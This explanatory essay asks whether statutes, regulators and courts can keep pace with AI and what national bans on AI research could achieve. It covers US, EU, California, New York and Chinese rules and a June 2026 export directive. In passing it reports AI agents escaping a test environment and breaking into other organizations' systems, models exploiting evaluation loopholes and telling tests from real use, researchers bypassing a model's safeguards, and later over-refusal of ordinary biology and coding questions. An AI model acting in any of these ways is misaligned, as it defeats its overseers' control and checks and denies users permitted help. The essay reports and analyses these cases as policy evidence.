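# Whether Law Can Keep Pace with AI Development, and What National Bans on AI Research Could Achieve

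## The two claims and the terms they use

To restrain the development of artificial intelligence (AI), a legislature can pass a statute, a regulator can require safety tests, and a court can order a company to stop or to pay. People who doubt that any of this will work usually make one of two claims, or both. One is that courts and legislatures move too slowly for a technology that changes within months. The other is that if one country banned the research, it would continue elsewhere, because no world government exists to make other countries do the same.

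The question became pressing in the second half of 2026, after AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on computers with little human direction) reached real computer systems without permission. According to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI*, models that OpenAI was testing broke out of an isolated environment and compromised Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models; Anthropic's Claude models gained unauthorized access to three organizations' systems; and a Meta model hacked another company after a mistake in a test setup gave it internet access. On November 30, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), outlined legislation to slow AI development. The same day, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI called for limits on how capable superintelligence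 (AI that exceeds human ability across most or all cognitive tasks) becomes relative to people. Two US bills that would ban superintelligence outright were in committee in November, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. Democrats have since won both chambers of the next Congress, Landes reported in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*, though the sponsors would have to reintroduce the bills there.

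### Frontier AI, training compute and dual-use technology

Both claims are mainly about frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses "general-purpose" for models and systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks, which excludes a program that only reads X-rays. A frontier model may be ordinary a year later, so a statute that names particular models or abilities can go out of date.

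Lawmakers therefore often define the frontier by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. During training, computers adjust the model's internal numbers over a huge body of examples, and the model acquires most of its abilities. The Standard reported that the House version of the superintelligence bill would pause work on systems at or above 10<sup>25</sup> operations. A chip that performs 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second would need about 317 years to reach that count. Ten thousand such chips working together at full efficiency would need less than twelve days.

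Compute is useful because a developer can calculate it before training starts, when nobody yet knows what the model will be able to do, but it is a rough proxy for ability. Bengio and colleagues point out that improvements increasingly come from techniques that developers apply after the initial training, including letting a model use more computing power while it works out an answer. Two models with the same training compute can differ a good deal in ability.

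AI is also a dual-use technology, meaning that it has both valuable civilian uses and dangerous or military ones. A model that finds flaws in software can help the software's owner repair them and an intruder exploit them. A ban takes away both uses. This makes AI harder to give up than something like nerve gas, which has few valuable civilian uses, and gives each government a reason to hope that others will give it up instead.

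### The speed claim

The first claim, as premises and a conclusion, is:

1. AI changes within months.
2. Law takes years: legislatures need years to pass a statute, and courts need years to settle what a law requires.
3. A rule that arrives after the technology has changed cannot constrain it.
4. Therefore, law cannot constrain AI.

In an earlier essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares lawmakers to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a full day to greet another tree. In four years, he writes, models went from barely producing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies, while Congress can take several years to act on anything. Wilf-Townsend (2026), in *Don't Count on Courts to Rein In Unregulated AI*, makes a similar argument about judges. *The New York Times* sued OpenAI and Microsoft in 2023, and by May 2026 the case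 had more than 1,300 docket entries and no resolution in sight, even in the trial court. He adds that delay makes judges more reluctant to rule against the industry, because companies invest and customers come to rely on the product while a case drags on. A judge who might have ruled against a new industry will hesitate once a large part of the economy depends on it.

Some of this slowness is deliberate. Thomson Reuters' *Law at the speed of innovation* describes courts and legislatures as "contemplative, cautious, and process driven" by design. Governments also have a reason to wait that is unrelated to procedure, since acting too early may lock in measures that do not work. But waiting for conclusive data may leave society exposed. Bengio and colleagues call this the evidence dilemma.

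People who agree that law moves more slowly than AI draw very different conclusions from this. The R Street Institute, a pro-market think tank in Washington, considers courts an unreliable way to govern fast-moving technology and prefers competitive markets. Wilf-Townsend wants more agency rulemaking, clearer lines of liability and quicker court procedures. Amodei wants a statute that requires safety testing. The last two clearly don't think slowness alone makes law ineffective, so the main point in dispute is whether a late rule can still constrain AI development.

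That premise is too strong. If Congress passed a testing requirement in 2028, it would still apply to the models of 2029, provided that its wording did not depend on how the models of 2026 worked. Some existing law also already applies to new technology. AI Frontiers' *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* explains that negligence law requires anyone who develops or deploys a new technology to take reasonable care, a duty that needs no amendment when a new kind of product appears. The duty applies from the start, even if a court takes years to decide what reasonable care meant in a given case.

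The premise does hold for harm that nobody can undo. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote in September that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of misaligned agents (agents pursuing ends their developers did not intend) might be able to take over the entire internet with a persistent network of hijacked computers. This is one executive's worry rather than a measured result. If something like it did happen, a rule made afterwards would be too late for its most important purpose, preventing the harm.

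### The reach claim

The second claim has a different structure:

1. A national ban binds only those within one state's power.
2. Actors capable of the research exist elsewhere.
3. Nobody can compel those actors to stop.
4. Therefore, a national ban cannot halt the research.

Few people dispute the opening premise, and the sponsors of the US bills evidently accept it. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary by Sanders and Casar, describes a duty on the United States to seek international agreements and use export controls, which are national rules on what goods, software or knowledge may go to foreign countries. Export controls also extend a state's power past its borders. A government that cannot forbid a foreign laboratory to train a model may still be able to deny it the chips.

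Even if nobody can compel foreign laboratories to stop, they might stop because their own governments fear the same dangers, or because they agree to stop if others do. The argument therefore also needs the premise that at least one capable actor will continue unless forced to stop. *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn't*, an essay from the Australian Institute of International Affairs, gives a reason to believe this. Washington would be unlikely to accept a freeze if it could not confirm that Beijing was keeping it, and Beijing would be unlikely to pause while American firms held a lead. Each side would have to slow down while suspecting that the other had not. On this account, the lack of verification, meaning ways for one state to check that another is keeping an agreement, is a bigger obstacle than the lack of a world government.

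Amodei holds a version of the claim. He calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build AI first. Infeasibility and undesirability need separate support, since either could be true without the other. Amodei also has an interest in the answer. Lotz (2026) noted in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that his essay appeared less than two weeks after Anthropic's stock market debut. That interest does not make him wrong, and in the same essay he asks for rules that would bind his own company.

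The same difficulty exists between companies. An analysis from Fudan University describes the reasoning behind one proposal for a conditional pause: a laboratory that stops alone falls behind technically and commercially and achieves little for safety, so a pause would need the leading laboratories of several countries, including both the United States and China. News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September and cited the competitive disadvantage as a reason for common standards. Even if the reach claim is correct, a national law can bind every domestic competitor at once, which no company's promise can do.

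### The kinds of law, and why the claims are independent

"Law" covers instruments that differ greatly in how fast they work and whom they bind. The speeds below are rough and vary by country.

| Instrument | Who makes it | Speed | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statute | A legislature | Months to years | Everyone within the state's power whom it covers |
| Agency rule | A regulator, using powers from a statute | Months to years, often less for updates | Those whom the statute lets the agency regulate |
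| Executive order | A president | Days, once someone has drafted it | Mainly the government's own departments |
| Damages suit | A court, after an injured party sues for money | Often years | The parties, though the ruling may guide later cases |
| Injunction | A court, ordering someone to do or stop something | Days to months for a preliminary one | The parties to the case and those acting with them |
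| Treaty | Two or more states | Usually years | The states that join |

Several of these combine. In delegated rulemaking, a legislature sets the aim and an agency writes and updates the details, so the slow step of passing a law happens once. Under the House bill, for instance, the head of a new department would adjust the compute threshold every year. Executive orders are quick but often require little. The one President Trump signed in June 2026 created a voluntary process for developers to share models with the government before release, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. A preliminary injunction, which applies while a case is undecided, can be quick and binding. Anthropic obtained one against the US Department of Defense, which had labeled the company a supply chain risk, and Wilf-Townsend treats it as the exception to the usual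 pace of AI litigation.

The table also shows why answering one claim does not answer the other. A US court could in principle order an American laboratory to stop a training run within days, but the order would have no force over a laboratory in Shanghai. A treaty could cover both laboratories but might take a decade to negotiate. Extending a treaty to more states can also slow it down, since each state whose consent is needed could delay it. How much this matters depends on how many states can do frontier research, because two states could probably reach an agreement more easily than a hundred.

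### Halting, slowing, making safer and compensating

People argue about whether law can "stop" or "control" AI without saying what would count as success. Those words can refer to at least four different aims.

In the reach claim, halting research means that nobody does it anywhere, so even one laboratory that continues defeats the aim. A ban has no built-in end, unlike a moratorium, which ends on a set date or when a condition is met. The bill from Sanders and Casar would permanently ban superintelligence and impose a moratorium on other advanced development until a new federal agency had rules in place.

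Research can be slowed to different degrees. Amodei says that "pacing" the frontier means giving developers time to make their models safe and having outsiders confirm that they have, not halting training or technical progress. His November proposal includes a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a powerful new model to develop its successors, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. Anthropic has also delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei calls that delay very substantial in a race where the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart, Lotz reported. By this measure, a national ban could achieve something without halting research, if laboratories abroad needed time to reach the point where the banned ones had stopped.

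The value of a delay depends on what people do with it. Amodei thinks that a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because the models were too weak to teach anyone much about the dangers of later ones, but that an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk. Representative Greg Casar, who sponsors the House bill, disagrees about the aim. "Blog posts are nice. Laws are better," he wrote in reply, and called for a ban on AI too powerful for humans to control. Merely postponing superintelligence is of little use to someone who believes that no amount of study will make it controllable.

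A law can also try to make AI research or its products safer without trying to slow the research. Amodei bases his version on the US Federal Aviation Administration. Qualified outsiders would test frontier models for specific dangers, and the government could block those that failed. A developer that passed could continue as fast as it liked. Such rules may slow development somewhat because tests take time, but continued research would not mean the rules had failed.

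Compensation addresses harm that has already happened. Tort law, under which injured people sue for damages, aims to compensate them, deter excessive risks and right wrongs, as AI Frontiers explains. Deterrence links compensation to safety, but the two are distinct. Amodei's proposed rules would leave tort liability in place, so a company that met every safety requirement might still have to pay damages, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), a Greek news report. Delay matters less for compensation than for other aims of the law, because a court can still award damages in 2030 for an injury in 2026. Damages are of no use after a catastrophe that leaves nobody to sue, and US courts may be unwilling to act before one happens. *The AI x-risk lawsuit waiting to happen*, a forum post by a non-lawyer, describes US law as reluctant to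 speculate about what might kill people.

The copyright case *Bartz v. Anthropic* shows how far these aims can diverge. A class of plaintiffs obtained a $1.5 billion settlement on the ground that the company had pirated their works. The judge avoided concluding, as Wilf-Townsend notes, that training a model on copyrighted text is itself unlawful, and developers have continued training.

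## The pacing problem: in what sense law lags technology

Lawyers use the term "pacing problem" for the claim that technology changes faster than anyone can make or revise the law that governs it. *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight* (Marchant, Allenby and Herkert, 2011), a collection of essays on the idea, describes the problem in two parts. Legislators tend to write laws for a technology as it exists at the time, as if it would not change. Meanwhile, the legislatures, agencies and courts that could update the rules have become slower over recent decades.

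In US agencies this slowing is known as ossification. According to Dickinson's *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), rulemaking has slowed because agencies have to work through cost-benefit requirements, environmental assessments and White House oversight, and because their lawyers rework drafts to survive the lawsuits they expect. Many agencies now avoid making rules and issue informal guidance instead.

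One example in the 2011 book involves smog. In 1990 Congress set increasingly strict duties for US states with too much ozone in their air, and tied those duties to the ozone standard of the time. The same statute required the Environmental Protection Agency to review that standard every five years. When the agency changed it in 1997, the duties no longer made sense, and extensive litigation followed. This is a good example of static drafting, but it is weak evidence that law moves too slowly, because Congress could have avoided the trouble in 1990 with a sentence that allowed for a new standard.

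### How the Collingridge dilemma differs

The pacing problem is easy to confuse with the Collingridge dilemma, which David Collingridge described in 1980. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (Carvão, Adler and colleagues, 2026) defines both. In the dilemma, a government can steer a technology early on but doesn't yet know what its effects will be. Once the effects are clear, people have built so much around the technology that changing it is expensive. This dilemma would exist however fast a legislature worked.

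If Congress could have passed any statute in a day in 2023, the pacing problem would largely have disappeared, but legislators still would not have known which tests to require of AI developers. Amodei says this is why Anthropic at first supported only transparency laws, which require developers to disclose their safety procedures and report serious incidents. He argues that a more ambitious statute might have created pointless paperwork and missed the worst risks.

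A legislature can also be slow to act on something that experts understand well. From 1958, US law banned any food additive found to cause cancer in animals, at any dose. Scientists soon learned that a large share of chemicals cause cancer in animals at very high doses, yet Congress waited until 1996 to exempt pesticide residues from the ban.

Entrenchment is usually gradual, as other businesses and technologies come to depend on a product. With AI it can be sudden, because some developers publish their models' weights, the learned numbers needed to run a model. As Bengio and colleagues point out, nobody can recall a model after such a release. A government would therefore have to require any changes to the model before its weights are published.

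The two problems make each other worse. In the evidence dilemma, for example, AI's capabilities change faster than anyone can gather evidence of their effects. Bengio and colleagues add that the pace of development makes it harder for institutions to build the capacity to govern AI. Passing laws more quickly would not help with either difficulty.

### Three kinds of lag

Bennett Moses (2007), in *Recurring Dilemmas*, is wary of the common picture of a race between law and technology. The picture assumes that the progress of each can be measured, but people who use it rarely explain what they are measuring. Many inventions require no legal change. The electric can opener, for example, saves time but required no new law. Anyone who claims that law lags therefore has to identify a particular rule and what is wrong with it. At least three things can be wrong, and each needs a different repair.

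Law lags technology in the plainest sense when no rule exists. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assessed how well 24 countries had prepared for frontier AI risks by the end of August 2026. Fewer than 30 percent of them, so at most seven, had relatively stable arrangements for reporting AI incidents and sharing near misses. The assessment covered more than statutes, so it is only a rough guide to gaps in the law. Still, in a country without any such arrangement, a developer whose model escaped from a test might have no duty to tell anyone, and creating that duty would require new law.

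In other cases a rule exists but no longer fits. Dickinson's main example is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a US anti-hacking statute from the 1980s. By 2021 computers were so common that the government's reading of the statute would have made it a crime to embellish an online dating profile, and the Supreme Court rejected that reading. With AI agents, the statute may instead cover too little, because it punishes people who intentionally access a computer without authorization. If an agent broke into a system that nobody had told it to enter, a prosecutor might be unable to show that any person intended the break-in. Congress could amend the statute, or a court could interpret it to cover such cases.

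An outdated rule can also hold technology back. Amodei notes that a new drug typically takes seven to eight years to get through the regulatory process, partly because regulators assume that most candidates will fail. If AI produced many more candidates, and better ones, that process could become a bottleneck. For uses of AI like this, he worries more that regulation will slow progress than that it will miss important risks.

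A rule may also fit a new technology well but go unenforced. Friedman's *Does Technology Require New Law?* (2001) includes changes in the cost of breaking and enforcing rules among the ways technology affects law. Fraud is illegal whether a caller uses his own voice or an AI copy of someone else's, but the copy makes him harder to trace. Long's *AI v. the Law* connects the pacing problem to the limited capacity of enforcement agencies, and observes that today's virtual spammers are often hard to identify. According to Bengio and colleagues, AI-assisted scams and blackmail are well documented, but systematic data on how common they are is limited. How much of this crime goes unpunished is therefore unknown. Hiring more investigators would probably help more than passing another statute against fraud.

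### How far AI can move while a bill is pending

In a June 2026 essay, Amodei compares lawmakers to Treebeard and writes that while Congress deliberates, AI could go from an amusing toy to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", his phrase for AI far more powerful than today's. This forecast assumes that the trends of the past decade continue for another year or two. He also judges that policymakers' first steps are at least a year behind the technology.

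METR, a research organization that tests AI models, measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of tasks the model completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long they would take a skilled person. If the horizon doubles every *d* months, it grows by a factor of 2<sup>*T*/*d*</sup> over *T* months. The table illustrates the gap between law and technology for a statute that takes 36 months, assuming the best models have a one-hour horizon when work on it begins.

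| Doubling time | Doublings in 36 months | Growth | Time horizon at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 5.1 | 35 times | 35 hours, almost a working week |
| 4 months | 9 | 512 times | 512 hours, about 13 working weeks |
| 89 days | 12.3 | About 5,000 times | About two and a half working years |

All three doubling times come from published estimates. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, 2026) gives a doubling time of 89 days since 2024, compared with about seven months for 2019 to 2025. The four-month figure is close to the 4.2 months in the UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026), which measures the length of task that models complete 80 percent of the time. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) also gives roughly four months. Bengio and colleagues report that agents can reliably complete some programming tasks of about half an hour, up from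 under ten minutes a year earlier. That is at least a threefold increase, or a doubling every seven and a half months or less.

In this calculation, the fastest estimate gives more than a hundred times as much growth as the slowest. METR corrected its method in March 2026, which lowered its measurements for recent models by up to 20 percent. It also warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current set of tasks. A measurement that started at one hour and doubled every four months would reach 16 hours after 16 months, so METR's current tasks could not confirm the remaining 20 months of the calculation. Bengio and colleagues consider it plausible that progress will slow, continue at its current rate or accelerate dramatically by 2030.

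Even if the trend continues, a time horizon 512 times as long does not make a model 512 times as dangerous or useful. METR's tasks mostly involve software and have clear right answers, while much real-world work is messier.

### Which rules go out of date

The calculation shows how outdated a drafter's understanding of AI could be by the time a bill passes. Whether the statute would be useful depends on what it requires.

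Suppose the drafters want to regulate only exceptional models, which they define as those that can complete eight-hour tasks. The best models at the time can manage one-hour tasks. If that length doubles every four months, frontier models will reach eight hours in a year, two years before the bill passes. On its first day, the statute would cover every frontier model and probably many ordinary ones. Developers would still have to obey it, but it would apply to far more of them than the drafters intended. A threshold based on training compute can also cover too few models, if developers learn to build equally capable ones with less compute.

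A duty to report incidents goes out of date much more slowly. The World Internet Conference defines an AI incident by its consequences, such as physical injury, disruption to critical infrastructure or loss of property. Since the definition doesn't mention a model's size or how it works, a developer could apply it as easily in 2029 as in 2026. Amodei's proposed legislation includes a narrower duty to report safety incidents promptly in four areas: cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control over AI, and automated research that could speed up the other three. That list reflects the worries of 2026, so it might need additions.

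Slow lawmaking would still matter, because the bill would not require developers to report anything during the 36 months it was pending. If the number of AI agents grew quickly after it passed, the agency might also receive more reports than its staff could read. Reports usually come after the harm, so this kind of law helps most when early incidents are small enough to learn from.

A duty to test models before release falls somewhere in between, because its wording could last for decades but someone would have to keep replacing the tests. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly tell tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. This is a reason to leave the tests to an agency instead of writing them into the statute.

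Bennett Moses argues that a drafter can reduce ordinary vagueness but cannot remove uncertainty that comes from an unforeseeable invention. She draws on cases like the US federal rules of civil procedure. In the 1930s, their drafters listed what one party to a lawsuit could demand from another, including documents, books, letters and photographs. By 1970, computers were common enough that the rule-makers added electronic data. She thinks lawmakers should rely less on finding wording that suits every future technology and more on agencies, courts and law reform bodies that can keep adjusting the law.

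### Does fast change call for fast lawmaking?

Dickinson accepts that law is slow, and he calls ossification "catastrophic" in fields such as AI. But he thinks legislators usually make things worse when they try to keep up. They have to guess where the technology is going, and the largest companies have the means and the motive to shape the rules in their favor. He would leave most new problems to general principles of property, contract and tort, which judges can apply to new facts as disputes arise.

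Part of his argument concerns the difference between rules and standards. A speed limit is a rule, whereas a ban on driving at an unreasonable speed is a standard, which lets a court consider the road, the weather and the car. Standards are easier to write than rules and adapt better to new facts, but it is harder to predict or decide what they require in a particular case. Montana used such a standard from 1995 until 1998, when the state's supreme court found it too vague. AI developers face similar uncertainty under negligence law, which requires them to take reasonable care.

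The historical part of the argument is less convincing for frontier AI. Dickinson describes a pattern of panic and overreaction, including to the printing press, comic books and elevators. Waiting to see whether comic books harmed children carried little risk, because a legislature could act later if they did. Amodei compares today's AI with aircraft and drugs, and suggests that future systems may be more like nuclear materials. The United States doesn't rely on lawsuits alone to control any of these. People have good reason to agree with Dickinson if they think AI's worst harms will be limited and reversible, but not if they expect a catastrophe.

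His own example also raises doubts about how quickly courts adapt. Federal appeals courts disagreed for decades about the anti-hacking statute before the Supreme Court settled the question in 2021. Standards spare the legislature some work, but part of the delay then occurs in the courts.

A related objection is that there is seldom a gap to close, because existing law already covers what people do with new technology. *Adapting the Law to Technological Change*, also by Bennett Moses, observes that killing someone is murder whether the killer uses bare hands or a newly designed device. It also repeats a story told by the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes about a Vermont justice of the peace who felt unable to decide a case about a butter churn because he could find no law of churns.

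This answers the claim that AI operates in a legal vacuum, but existing law may still lack some duties that people want. Bennett Moses herself gives the example of a US statute that forbade employers to discriminate against people with disabilities but probably did not protect a healthy person whose genes made a later illness likely. Congress passed a separate law on genetic discrimination in 2008. Similarly, negligence law may allow an injured person to sue a developer who released an AI model carelessly, but it does not require the developer to let outsiders test the model before release.

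One can also deny that law is inherently slow. Congress passed the USA PATRIOT Act, a long and complicated statute, within seven weeks of the attacks of September 11, 2001. Governments can also choose to go slower. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the European Union postponed duties it had already enacted for high-risk AI. Long notes that some people welcome the lag because an industry cannot capture regulation that does not exist.

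The evidence partly supports this view. Amodei recalls that in 2023 and 2024 it was hard to convince most policymakers that anything other than a hands-off approach made sense, which sounds more like a lack of will than a slow procedure. A determined majority could shorten that part of the delay and relax some of the procedures that slow agencies down, though relaxing them would give the public less chance to comment and probably lead agencies to make more mistakes. But Amodei also says the right policies would have been difficult to design even if the will had existed, because the worst effects had not yet appeared. Even a unanimous Congress would have to wait for evidence of what new models do, or act without it.

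## How fast legislatures and governments have acted on AI

California and China have each gone from a published proposal to a binding duty on AI within a year. The European Union's AI Act took years, as the speed claim assumes laws do. The table gives the main dates for five AI laws, with intervals in calendar months. The AI Act has three rows because its duties start at different times.

| Law | Proposal | Adoption | First binding duty | First possible sanction | Months from proposal to duty | Months from proposal to sanction |
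|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, banned uses | April 2021 | May 2024 | February 2025 | August 2025 | 46 | 52 |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | April 2021 | May 2024 | August 2025 | August 2026 | 52 | 64 |
| EU AI Act, high-risk uses | April 2021 | May 2024 | December 2027 or August 2028 | December 2027 or August 2028 | 80 or 88 | 80 or 88 |
| California, SB 1047 | February 2024 | None (veto in September 2024) | None | None | None | None |
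| California, SB 53 | January 2025 | September 2025 | January 2026 | January 2026 | 12 | 12 |
| New York, RAISE Act | March 2025 | December 2025 | November 2026 (registration) | January 2027 | 20 | 22 |
| China, interim measures on generative AI | April 2023 | July 2023 | August 2023 | August 2023 | 4 | 4 |

The European Commission proposed the AI Act 19 months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Its draft regulated AI according to its use and had no separate rules for general-purpose models. Lawmakers added those during the negotiations. If the EU had finished within a year, the law would have lacked separate rules for the models that people now worry about most, so the slow procedure helped somewhat.

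The Commission could not fine providers of general-purpose models until 27 months after the AI Act was adopted. The first duties for "high-risk" uses, such as hiring and credit scoring, were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but an amending law that entered into force six days earlier postponed them, the National Law Review reported. The Commission had proposed that change in November 2025, so the EU took about eight months to postpone duties that had taken more than three years to adopt.

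California's AI safety law, SB 53, imposed its first duties 12 months after it was proposed and 23 months after the proposal of SB 1047, an earlier and stronger bill. SB 1047 would have required developers of the most expensive models to hire outside auditors and to be able to shut their models down. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, partly because it singled out models by size and cost when smaller ones might prove just as dangerous. Exactly a year later he signed SB 53, which mainly requires large developers to publish their safety procedures and report serious incidents.

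In New York, more than half of the delay came after the governor signed the bill. The RAISE Act, which has similar aims to SB 53, takes effect on January 1, 2027, and developer registration begins in November 2026, according to WXXI News's *NYS commission examining AI impacts on workforce* (2026) and Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). A legislature could shorten that wait without changing its procedures.

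China's measures took effect less than nine months after ChatGPT was released, faster than any other law in the table. The Cyberspace Administration of China and six other agencies issued them without a vote in any legislature. The measures apply to services offered to the public in China and do not restrict research and development that stays inside a company or university.

If the length of task that the best models can complete doubles every four months, it doubles once while a government prepares rules like China's and grows eightfold in the twelve months that SB 53 took. The five laws show that legislation does not always take years. They also suggest that laws pass faster when they require less of developers, though five are too few to establish a pattern.

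### Congress and the dispute over state laws

The United States Congress is a much better example of law failing to keep pace with AI. By the start of December 2026, it had not passed a general statute on frontier AI. Much of the dispute is over preemption, in which a federal law displaces state laws on the same subject. The Senate rejected a broad preemption proposal by 99 votes to 1 in July 2025, and an attempt to attach one to the annual defense bill also failed, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

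President Trump then tried to discourage state AI laws without going through Congress. In December 2025, he directed the Commerce Department to withhold some of a $42.5 billion broadband fund from states whose laws it considered onerous. Colorado's attorney general threatened to sue, and by June the effort had stalled, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026).

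That article describes a more ambitious attempt, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published it as a 269-page discussion draft on June 4, 2026. It would have barred states for three years from regulating how companies build AI, but not how people use it. In return, developers that had trained the most powerful models and had more than $500 million in annual revenue would have had to publish safety plans and admit licensed auditors every six months. Companies that broke the rules could have faced civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. Tech Times reported that House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, despite Trahan's part in it.

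In the Senate, Marsha Blackburn had already released a draft that would displace state laws only where they conflicted with it, according to Mondaq's *Congress Takes Aim At AI*. The choice between these approaches matters a good deal for speed. States that keep their powers, such as California or New York, can act without waiting for Congress. Freezing state law would leave Congress, which has been the slowest of these legislatures, as the only one able to respond to new models.

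At a discussion in May, Andy Jung of TechFreedom, a technology policy group, argued that federal preemption becomes harder over time as states adopt differing laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Debate In Congress’s Hands* (2026).

After the November elections, Democrats will hold majorities in both chambers, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The roundup also cites a Politico report that Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act, another bill she wrote with Obernolte, so that it would displace only less strict state laws. Obernolte has not agreed to the changes. The new majority cannot legislate on its own, because most bills need 60 Senate votes to get past a filibuster and overriding a presidential veto takes two thirds of both chambers. Some incoming committee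 leaders are already lobbying against a special panel on AI because it would take work from their committees.

Much of this delay comes from disagreement in Congress about what states should give up in exchange for federal rules, rather than from the time it takes to write a bill. Obernolte and Trahan produced a detailed draft, but the disagreement continues.

### The directive of June 2026

The executive branch can act much faster than a legislature. On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released its Claude Fable 5 model to customers worldwide. At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on June 12, it received a US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5 and a related model, Claude Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order covered those inside the United States as well as abroad, including Anthropic's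 own foreign employees. Anthropic disabled both models for every customer the same day.

Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are versions of one underlying model. Fable 5 had safeguards against misuse and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had some of those safeguards removed and went to a much smaller group. Companies had also built the models into their own software, so a foreign employee could use one without logging in to Anthropic's website. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's note to clients, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, points out that Anthropic shut off everyone instead of trying to sort users by nationality.

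The directive's legal basis was export control. US rules treat the release of controlled technology to a foreign national inside the country as a "deemed export" to that person's home country. Anthropic wrote that the government had cited "national security authorities", without naming a statute. The Commerce Department's export powers ordinarily rest on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Greenberg Traurig describes the directive as the first known use of export control powers against a particular frontier model on national security grounds.

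Officials were worried about a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. *Fable's Return and Fallout*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reported that researchers at Amazon had used the model to obtain information on carrying out a cyberattack. The risk analysis firm RANE (2026) reported that Amazon had passed its findings to the Trump administration and that the White House was concerned about China gaining access.

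Anthropic complied with the order but objected to it. The company wrote that the government's letter gave no details of the danger and that officials had offered only verbal evidence. It had reviewed a report that it believed was the source of the concern, and concluded that other publicly available models could do the same things. It added that no developer can yet make safeguards impossible to bypass, and that companies could hardly release new models if every such weakness justified withdrawing one.

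The government relaxed the order in stages. On June 26 it allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers, but Fortune (2026) noted that the restrictions on Fable 5 had not changed. On June 30, 18 days after the directive, the Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models, according to an Anthropic notice reproduced by Willison (2026). *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick confirmed the change. Customers began to regain access to Fable 5 on July 1.

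In return, Anthropic had to add safeguards that blocked some cybersecurity requests and sent them to a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8. Some users then complained that Fable 5 refused basic biology questions and had become more restrictive about ordinary programming.

The directive did very little to restrain AI development. It restricted access to two finished models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, but did not require Anthropic to stop training new ones. The company's other models, including Opus 4.8, remained available throughout. Foreign employees could no longer use the two models in their work, which may have slowed some research as a side effect. The case is good evidence that a government can take a product off the market within hours, but much weaker evidence that it could halt research as quickly, since officials would first have to find out what research a company was doing.

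### The voluntary alternatives

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed in the same month, instead set up the voluntary process for sharing models with the government before release. The order expressly disclaims any power to require a license.

The difference between an invitation and an order may be smaller in practice than on paper. *Fable's Return and Fallout* describes the government's preview of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models, before their wider release in July, as mandatory. A company that had just watched the government shut off a competitor's best model would have good reason to cooperate, even if the executive order made cooperation voluntary.

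On September 29, Trump signed another voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The companies agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Trump called the accord "morally binding", but NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) makes clear that no court could enforce it. Agreements like this are quick to reach because they don't need a legislature's approval and signatories risk no penalty.

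### What speed costs

The June directive was quick partly because it skipped steps that make rules more reliable, such as testing the evidence. A legislature or agency writing a rule would normally publish its reasons and let companies and outside experts challenge them, but Anthropic had to respond to evidence it had mostly heard about in conversation. Anthropic's claim that the problem was minor also deserves some skepticism, since it was losing customers at the time. The government lifted the controls only after Anthropic had added safeguards. That might mean that the danger was real, or only that the company was willing to add safeguards to get its product back.

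Appeals also take time. If the directive rested on the Export Control Reform Act, Anthropic would have had little chance in court, because the statute exempts export decisions from most of the judicial review that agencies usually face, though a company could still bring a constitutional claim. Anthropic negotiated instead, but its position was weak because its two best models were offline.

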